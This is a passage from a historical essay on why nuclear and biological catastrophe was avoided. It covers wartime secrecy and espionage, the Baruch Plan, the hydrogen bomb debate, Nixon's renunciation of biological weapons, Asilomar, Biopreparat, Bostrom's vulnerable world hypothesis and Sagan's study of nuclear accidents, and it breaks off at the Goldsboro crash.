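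The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that the problem was impurities in the graphite. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron without American help a few months after Bothe's test. The Americans had doubts about graphite too. According to a summary of the research published by EPJ, equally discouraging tests in January 1941 put both Fermi and Bothe off it. Ord adds that Soviet physicists had published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the countries that needed it did not notice.

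Even with a better moderator, Germany would not have built a bomb without a much larger effort. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German project involved fewer than a hundred people and about two million dollars, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. They think the scientists deliberately avoided success. Other historians reject that view, but the small scale of the work is not in doubt. The withheld measurement may have deprived the Germans of one chance to reconsider graphite, but it does little to explain their failure.

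Katja Grace reached a similar verdict when she studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference to what actually happened, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. This verdict seems fair to Szilard, who could not have known in 1940 how small the German project would remain.

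### From voluntary silence to restricted data

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the censorship campaign was Szilard's most important contribution because of the institutions that grew out of it. He told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that secrecy began with individuals and spread to the physics journals. Civilian government agencies then took it over, and by 1943 the army was in charge. Even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

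The army divided the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, into compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, was a partial exception. Oppenheimer, its director, insisted that the scientists there be free to discuss each other's work, which probably sped up the design but also made a spy there more valuable.

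The wartime system did keep some discoveries out of print. *Secrets*, Bernstein's review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, mentions that the Berkeley team that discovered plutonium submitted two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, which did not publish the details until after the war.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy permanent by creating the legal category of restricted data, which covered the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government releases it. This would include a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home. Passing on restricted data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The act also cut off most nuclear cooperation with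 Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb. Britain then built its own bomb, but this is a poor test of whether secrecy works, because those scientists remembered work from Los Alamos.

The law faced its hardest test in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without ever having access to secret documents. He did this partly to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about weapons. The government argued that the result was still restricted data, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. He reasoned that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war.

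During the appeal, a researcher found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a self-taught student of nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government can forbid people to publish what they have worked out for themselves. By then four other countries already had hydrogen bombs, so secrecy could do little to stop a capable state from building one. It may have done more to hinder weaker states, but they would first have needed an atomic bomb.

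### Spies and silent journals

The Manhattan Project did not keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. In July 1941 a British committee concluded in the MAUD report that a uranium bomb was feasible. By September Moscow had a summary, which Ord attributes to John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to secret war files. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium.

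The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British programme in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it goes off. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, passed on information about the same design. One Soviet estimate put the total material from espionage at 10,000 typed pages. Compartmentalization limits the damage from an ordinary leak, but it could not protect the bomb's design from a physicist whose job was to work on it.

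Ord cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years, but the stolen documents did not replace Soviet research. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev as saying that Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, used the American papers to check his own team's results. Kurchatov also had to consider that some of the stolen material might be false.

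Ord concludes that key ideas leaked about two months to two years after each breakthrough. The MAUD summary fits the lower figure. The upper figure depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. News of plutonium took about two years to reach Moscow if the breakthrough was isolating the element in early 1941, but nearly three if it was the idea that Turner withheld in May 1940. The estimate also rests on the success of a single spying power, the Soviet Union, which had unusually large networks of sympathizers in Britain and America. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little. Ord acknowledges this objection but still expects spying to work well for those who invest in it.

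Secrecy could also alert rivals to the work it was meant to hide. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force officer, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were working on a secret bomb project, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. Ord dates the Soviet inference from these physicists' absence from the journals to 1940, two years before Flerov's letter. It is hard to say how much the letter influenced Stalin, because intelligence reports supported the same conclusion.

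The Americans made a similar slip with the Smyth Report, an official account of the project released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. The report was meant to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. Its first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The authorities removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

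The bombing of Hiroshima had by then revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb project would succeed with enough money and effort. Before August 1945, a government considering such a project risked spending a fortune on something that might never work.

### Delay and prevention

The best evidence that secrecy delayed the spread of knowledge comes from what Soviet scientists failed to work out for themselves. They assumed that a reactor had to be a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, which would not run on natural uranium, and they corrected the mistake only after spies told them in 1943 that natural uranium could work. They also missed plutonium for years. Without spies, they might have learned of it only in August 1945. Their bomb was not necessarily delayed by the same amount, because the Soviet Union could have done little with the information during the worst of the German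 invasion, and a shortage of uranium later held it back as well.

It is much harder to show that secrecy prevented anyone from building a bomb. Germany is the only country that scientists deliberately withheld results from and that never built one, but it had larger obstacles than ignorance. Physicists also kept rediscovering what others were hiding. Americans, Germans and Britons all worked out the idea of plutonium within about a year. In an American government experiment in the 1960s, young physicists with no access to secret designs produced a workable design of their own. No terrorist group built a nuclear weapon during the Cold War, but none is known to have obtained enough fissile material either, so their failure is weak evidence that secrecy stopped them.

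### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy also made some dangers worse. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant had been storing uranium solutions dangerously because nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which allows a chain reaction to start with much less uranium. The army allowed Los Alamos to explain the danger only after a visiting scientist noticed it. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area, but the Soviet government did not admit the explosion for more than thirty years. Secrecy also hid the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty.

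Secrecy harmed even the projects it was supposed to protect. Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in the graphite. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, and the American programme lost time until a visitor from Britain told them about the report. Secrecy also harmed political decisions. Roosevelt restricted nuclear policy to a small group, and his adviser Vannevar Bush told the bomb scientists not to discuss that policy. Harry Truman was vice president for nearly three months without learning what the project was for, and four months after becoming president he was responsible for the bombing of two cities.

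*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research comparing AI with nuclear weapons, reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organization and that it undermines the trust cooperation requires. They also count excessive secrecy among the reasons support faded for the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Rivalry and concerns about sovereignty also weakened the plan, so openness alone might not have saved it.

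The wartime spying makes their point about trust more persuasive. Moscow knew that its allies were building a bomb without telling it, and by 1945 it knew they were trying to corner the world's uranium. American and British secrecy therefore damaged Soviet trust without hiding the project. Bush warned Truman in September 1945 that a closed system would benefit the Soviet Union more than the United States, because Soviet spies would still collect American results while American scientists learned little in return. He also pointed out that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from the Russians without keeping them from most American scientists too.

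## Restraint by scientists and governments as the explanation

Restraint means that people who had a weapon, or could have built one, chose not to go as far as they could, whereas secrecy can stop only people who do not yet have one. In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons after 25 years of development, without asking for anything in return. In 1974 biologists put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field because a few colleagues asked them to. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, though their opponents had none. Fear of retaliation explains little of this. But governments also rejected two ambitious proposals for restraint, and the Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty it had helped to write.

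### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946, consultants to the US State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal, proposed a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. According to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the idea came in effect from the physicists Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. A country that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions long before it had a bomb.

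Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. Neither side was willing to go first, and in July the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific while the talks continued.

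Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose research Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs and what they had learned from building them. But a fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and it is hard to think of terms on which he would have stopped it.

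The negotiations continued after any real hope of agreement was gone. The *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), published by the Federation of American Scientists, which bomb scientists had founded, printed a complaint from members at the Brookhaven laboratory. They still thought the original 1946 scheme was sound, but they said the American delegation was wrong to insist on a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and United Nations records show the main powers were still consulting eight weeks after that test.

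### The hydrogen bomb debate

Several American scientists and officials wanted to answer the Soviet test with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he said he believed that a memorandum of his had started the discussion. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme.

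Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and all eight opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. York stresses this estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer of being too pessimistic about the prospects. The advisers objected to the bomb's explosive power. Its makers could increase that power without limit by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and one bomb might devastate 150 to 1,000 square miles. Nobody could use such a weapon on a military target without killing a vast number of civilians.

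Six of the advisers wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb, and hoped that other countries would follow. Fermi and Rabi, who called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, and instruments abroad would probably detect a test.

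Both groups also argued that if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate against an attack with it by using its large stock of atomic bombs. In the deterrence formula, the loss *L* was already so great that increasing it would deter hardly anyone else.

York points out that the Super was the only nuclear weapon the advisers opposed. In the same report, they asked for more fissile material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes a fission explosion more efficient.

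Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, so an American refusal would at best make the United States a second-class power. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that scientists should not be recommending strategy, according to the encyclopedia article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*.

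The debate over the hydrogen bomb was supposed to be secret, but the *New York Times* ran a long article about the weapon on 18 January 1950 (History Today, *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*). The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee soon came out in favour of it. On 31 January, Truman announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

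An American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet Union from building one. Soviet physicists were already working on designs by 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, the most important of them, later wrote that Stalin would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the advisers' case against the bomb did not depend on Soviet cooperation. Herbert York had run the Livermore laboratory, which was founded to develop hydrogen bombs, yet he concluded that the advisers had been basically correct. If he was right, the United States could safely have held back even if the Soviet Union did not.

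The scientists' opposition was also less steady than their language suggests. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and were backing work on it again by 1947. Fermi continued to support it until the month of the meeting. After Truman's decision, some physicists refused to take part, but Fermi and Hans Bethe, another opponent, later helped. The refusals made little difference because enough capable people were willing to do the work.

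### Nixon and biological weapons

Lee DuBridge, one of the six advisers who had called in 1949 for an unconditional promise not to develop the hydrogen bomb, was President Nixon's science adviser in 1969. He supported renouncing biological weapons, and Nixon did so that November.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson learned about the American biological weapons programme in 1963, while working for the government's arms control agency. The programme had started during the Second World War and was by then very extensive, he explained in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. Its defenders told him that disease was a much cheaper way to kill than nuclear bombs, and he realized that this was a reason for the United States to avoid such weapons. Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* summarizes his argument that cheap weapons of mass destruction would put the United States at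 a disadvantage, because smaller countries could have them too. Very few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, but if Americans perfected a cheap alternative, they would show poorer enemies how to threaten them.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the government papers on what followed. In April 1969 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected more of the public criticism that the Vietnam War had stirred up. Meselson sent studies to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague, arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little military use. The president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks, and in October DuBridge urged Kissinger to accept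 their recommendation.

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, delivered on 25 November, Nixon (1969) renounced biological weapons completely and limited future work to defence. He said that their effects could be uncontrollable and might include global epidemics. For chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not use them first. The secret order behind the speech, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. It also allowed research on offensive uses of disease where necessary to plan a defence.

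The speech did not settle what would happen to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another toxin meant to make enemy soldiers ill. Nixon gave these up in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes this decision to Meselson.

The biological weapons Nixon gave up worked, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that he ended the programme just when it had finally succeeded. But they were of little value to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon also wanted the credit, and the day after he ended the programme he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have done it. Although these motives were self-interested, the United States destroyed its arsenal within three years without knowing whether Moscow would do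 the same. However, the Central Intelligence Agency secretly kept small quantities of several agents, including smallpox and 100 grams of anthrax, as a Senate investigation revealed in 1975.

Nixon had also endorsed a British proposal for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban the production and possession of a whole category of weapons. It allowed work with dangerous microbes only for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto an investigation.

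### How a taboo forms

Nixon's decision looks mostly like prudence. Some political scientists think that restraint also rests on a taboo against using certain weapons at all.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why people condemn gas more than high explosives, which also kill horribly. He attributed this to the history of gas, not to its being uniquely cruel or useless in war. In 1899 governments at a conference in The Hague banned shells designed to spread poisonous gas, before any army had such shells ready for war. Germany broke the ban in spirit in 1915 and other countries followed, but they felt obliged to make excuses. Germany, for example, pointed out that its gas had come from cylinders, not shells. Governments renewed the ban in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. They came to treat every kind of poison gas as forbidden, however small the dose, and to regard not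 using it as part of being a civilized country.

A ban this broad is easy to recognize, but exceptions can weaken it. An August 1969 letter to Kissinger in the Meselson Archive (1969) describes a meeting of scientists about chemical and biological weapons. They worried that American use of tear gas in Vietnam had made gas masks almost routine and was lowering psychological barriers to lethal gas. Nixon exempted tear gas anyway three months later.

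The taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after the bombing of Hiroshima, which most Americans approved of at the time. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributes the change to peace movements, fear of fallout, and campaigning at the United Nations by countries without the bomb. The Soviet Union encouraged this, partly because the Americans were ahead in nuclear weapons and had more to lose from a stigma. The longer nuclear weapons went unused, the more abnormal using them seemed, and arms control treaties reinforced the idea that these weapons were different. The American government resisted the taboo at first. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that it would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was already constraining them.

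The deterrence formula helps to show how a taboo differs from prudence. If the victim cannot retaliate, *p* is zero, and a prudent leader has only practical costs, such as angry allies, to set against the gain. A taboo adds a moral cost, *M*, that does not depend on retaliation, so the leader refrains when

*p* × *L* + *M* > *G*

even if *p* is zero. A very strong taboo makes *M* larger than any possible gain, and the leader never considers the attack at all.

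It is hard to tell which of these is at work. A president who thinks a nuclear strike would be useful and harmless to his country, but holds back because voters would be appalled, is acting out of prudence, but only because other people hold the taboo. Tannenwald counts this as an effect of the taboo, which seems right, since without the voters' belief he would have no backlash to fear. Researchers have since tested her theory against particular crises and in opinion surveys, with mixed results. The theory also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and both superpowers built enormous arsenals during the decades when, by her account, the taboo was getting stronger.

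### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. When colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and infected people, Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, recombinant DNA methods had made such work possible for many laboratories.

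In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss the dangers. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

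About 140 people, most of them scientists, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Researchers would do the more worrying experiments only in specially equipped laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would not yet do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research in America, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could cut off funding to anyone who ignored them.

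This was a sacrifice for ambitious people in a competitive field, but a small one. The pause lasted seven months and covered only certain experiments, and the scientists wanted to resume as soon as it was acceptable to do so. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from regulating them. The organizers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference did nothing about governments that wanted dangerous microbes.

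### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and within about two years its leaders had approved a huge expansion of the programme. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), prominent Soviet biologists encouraged them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior member of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the new genetics could produce better weapons. He also wanted to modernize Soviet biology, and the military had the money to do it.

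Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, founded in 1974, which posed as a civilian developer of vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and that the whole programme, including the military and agricultural institutes, employed about 60,000. He also described tons of stockpiled smallpox and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make 300 tons of anthrax in a single wartime production run. The American stocks that Nixon ordered destroyed included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax, although that figure is a stockpile and the Stepnogorsk figure is a production capacity. Researchers have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but other veterans' accounts and surviving documents confirm that the programme was enormous.

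Western intelligence agencies suspected from the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and more strongly after an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they could not prove it. They got firm evidence only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years by then, and for about eighteen when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

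Some of the people involved believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler lists grounds for the suspicion, including the CIA's hidden stocks, the permission to study offensive uses, and a retired American general's claim in 1964 that clouds of brucellosis bacteria could stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. Alibek wrote that he believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he toured American facilities with a Soviet delegation and found none. His suspicion was sincere, but suspicion does not explain the decision very well, because the CIA's stocks came to light in 1975, after the expansion had begun.

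The Biological Weapons Convention gave Soviet leaders a chance to gain an advantage over a disarming rival with little risk of being caught, and its moral force did not stop them. If the treaty had provided for inspections, inspectors might still have missed Biopreparat, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. But they would have had a right to ask questions, and lying to them would have been harder than denying press reports. The treaty did have some influence. Soviet leaders considered the programme shameful enough to hide from most of their own officials. After Pasechnik exposed it, the British and American governments could demand that Moscow keep its promise, which they could not have done without the treaty.

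### Whose interests arms control served

Most scientists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons from the late 1950s onward gave up on abolishing them. They aimed instead for "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, rejects the usual account of these scientists as independent thinkers who restrained the military. He makes this argument in his 2025 book *Strange Stability*, which he discusses in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*.

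Wilson found that strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and later used the theory to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many of the scientists had ties to weapons contractors and other parts of the national security state, and they consistently recommended more research to build better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as utopian, arguing that nobody could verify it and that whoever rearmed first would have a dangerous advantage, since nobody could forget how to make the bomb. Wilson observes that this conclusion was convenient for the organizations they represented.

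The 1949 report fits Wilson's argument fairly well, since the advisers who called the hydrogen bomb a possible weapon of genocide also asked for more atomic bombs. His criticism of the arms controllers' case against disarmament is less convincing, because their case could be both convenient and true. Biopreparat was the kind of secret rearmament they had warned about, and protecting missiles in submarines and silos reduced the incentive to strike first, whatever the motives of the people who recommended it. Wilson's description does not fit everyone who advised the government on weapons. Meselson and DuBridge wanted the United States to abolish its biological weapons, and they succeeded.

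### Why restraint sometimes held

Scientists and governments showed restraint when they had little to lose by it. Nixon could give up germ weapons because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose, and biologists only had to pause some of their experiments for seven months. Stalin had no substitute for the atomic bomb in 1946. In 1949 the American advisers argued that atomic bombs were a good enough substitute for the hydrogen bomb, but they did not persuade the Joint Chiefs or the president.

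Restraint was also easier when a government did not need its rival's cooperation. The United States could answer a Soviet biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it could give up its own biological weapons without a Soviet agreement. The Baruch Plan, however, could not begin without Soviet consent. The United States chose to develop the Super because it feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, even though its advisers had explained why it could tolerate the Soviets having one.

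The difficulty of checking compliance had less influence than one might expect on which weapons the United States gave up. Truman never tried to negotiate a ban on hydrogen bombs, even though it would have been relatively easy to monitor because tests are hard to hide. Nixon later accepted a ban on biological weapons that was almost impossible to monitor. Verification mattered more to whether governments kept such promises after making them.

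The biologists' pause had no inspectors either, but a scientist who broke it would have gained very little. Academic researchers make their reputations by publishing, so anyone who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it. They also depended on grants and on the approval of colleagues who had accepted the pause. Scientists at Biopreparat, by contrast, were paid and promoted by a government that wanted the forbidden work done and kept it secret.

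## Luck as the explanation

Restraint works only if few people have the weapons. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb at home, promises between governments would have offered little protection. Restraint also doesn't help when a computer wrongly reports an attack, because officers who believe the report think they are retaliating.

People who credit luck make two independent claims. The first is that physics happened to make nuclear bombs hard to build. The second is that several incidents nearly led to a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war, and that chance determined how they ended.

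### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot uninvent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care or wisdom.

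Bostrom illustrates a black ball with his "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees at once that he must keep this secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread it. Even if he tells nobody, physics will advance until an inventive student can work it out.

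If he persuaded Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the government could not explain why. The physicists it had put out of work would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. A few of those would tell colleagues in order to impress them, or publish in protest. Spies would carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would probably discover it anyway.

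The government could try to control the materials instead. It could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but it could not abolish metal, people would hide some of the banned materials, and broken glass would lie around for decades. Some people would want to use the bomb, whether from hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Bostrom and van der Merwe point out in *How vulnerable is the world?* that halving this group would not halve the danger. If ten million people could make the bomb and one in a million of them used it each year, there would be about ten explosions a year. With half as many willing users there would be about five, and the chance of a year without any would still be below 1 percent.

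In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb. He concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

The steps about secrecy in Bostrom's scenario are plausible, since the real Szilard could not persuade even one laboratory in Paris to keep quiet. The word "lucky" needs more care, because as far as anyone knows the laws of physics could not have been different. But nobody in 1933 knew how hard a bomb would be to make, and the difficulty owed nothing to human foresight. That is enough to support Bostrom's historical point, however likely or unlikely an easier bomb ever was.

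Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) adds a calculation that makes the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb look less inevitable. An explosion of one kiloton, a thousand tons of TNT, releases about 4 trillion joules. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs roughly $50,000. The energy in a bomb is cheap, and the expense comes from the particular ways of releasing it that are physically possible. Nielsen also quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who said that someone with about a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide could make a crude bomb from high explosives and goods from a hardware store.

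### Objections to the urn

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias. Hanson had never seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, germs, bombs or anything else, though many people in the technology world believed it. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams.

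Hanson also cites the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. He worries that people who reason from extreme and unlikely scenarios will favour more government control without weighing equally extreme scenarios where that control goes wrong. This is a fair warning about Bostrom's remedies, which include far more surveillance and stronger global government, but it does not affect the claim about the 1930s. If the dangerous discoveries so far have all been hard to use, for whatever reason, one would expect small groups to have gained little destructive power.

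Nielsen proposes an opposite hypothesis, the "Friendly World", in which people are extremely unlikely to find a technology that makes ruin nearly inevitable. He thinks the truth may lie anywhere between the two. He rejects the argument that if nuclear explosions were easy to cause, one would have happened by accident long ago. Accidents produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, he answers, whereas people who understand physics can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Only ignorance protects its inhabitants, who have never seen fire. Once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one person can set the whole surface alight.

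Luck in nature may also have helped deterrence. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe a "safe first strike", a technology that lets one side destroy all the other's weapons before they can be fired. Missile submarines helped rule this out during the Cold War. Engineers deserve credit for building the submarines, but it was luck that radar and light do not penetrate far enough into the sea to reveal them.

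None of this explains why the governments that did have bombs avoided setting them off by mistake.

### Why complicated systems fail

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz about the spread of nuclear weapons, examined how well the American military had controlled its nuclear arsenal. He compared two theories about dangerous technology.

Researchers at Berkeley developed high reliability theory from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. They believed that organizations can run hazardous systems almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people to act correctly on the spot and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity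 lets small faults combine in ways that no designer foresaw. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene.

Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory. Officers want safety, but they also want to keep weapons ready to fire and protect their careers, so they may hide mistakes or blame an individual for a fault in the system. He also argued that backups can cause accidents, because an extra alarm can itself give a false warning and people take more risks when they think a backup will save them.

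Sagan had expected American nuclear weapons to favour the optimists, since no bomb had ever gone off by accident, but what he found in the archives moved him towards Perrow. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made that alarm sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought war had begun and were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan's theory leads us to expect failures like this one, in which a safety device creates the danger.

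Still, no accident caused a nuclear explosion at Volk Field or anywhere else. Sagan's evidence shows that the safeguards interacted badly, but how close any of those failures came to a nuclear explosion is less clear and has to be worked out for each incident.

### Goldsboro, 24 January 1961

Shortly after midnight, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs began leaking fuel, lost a wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had an explosive power of almost four megatons.

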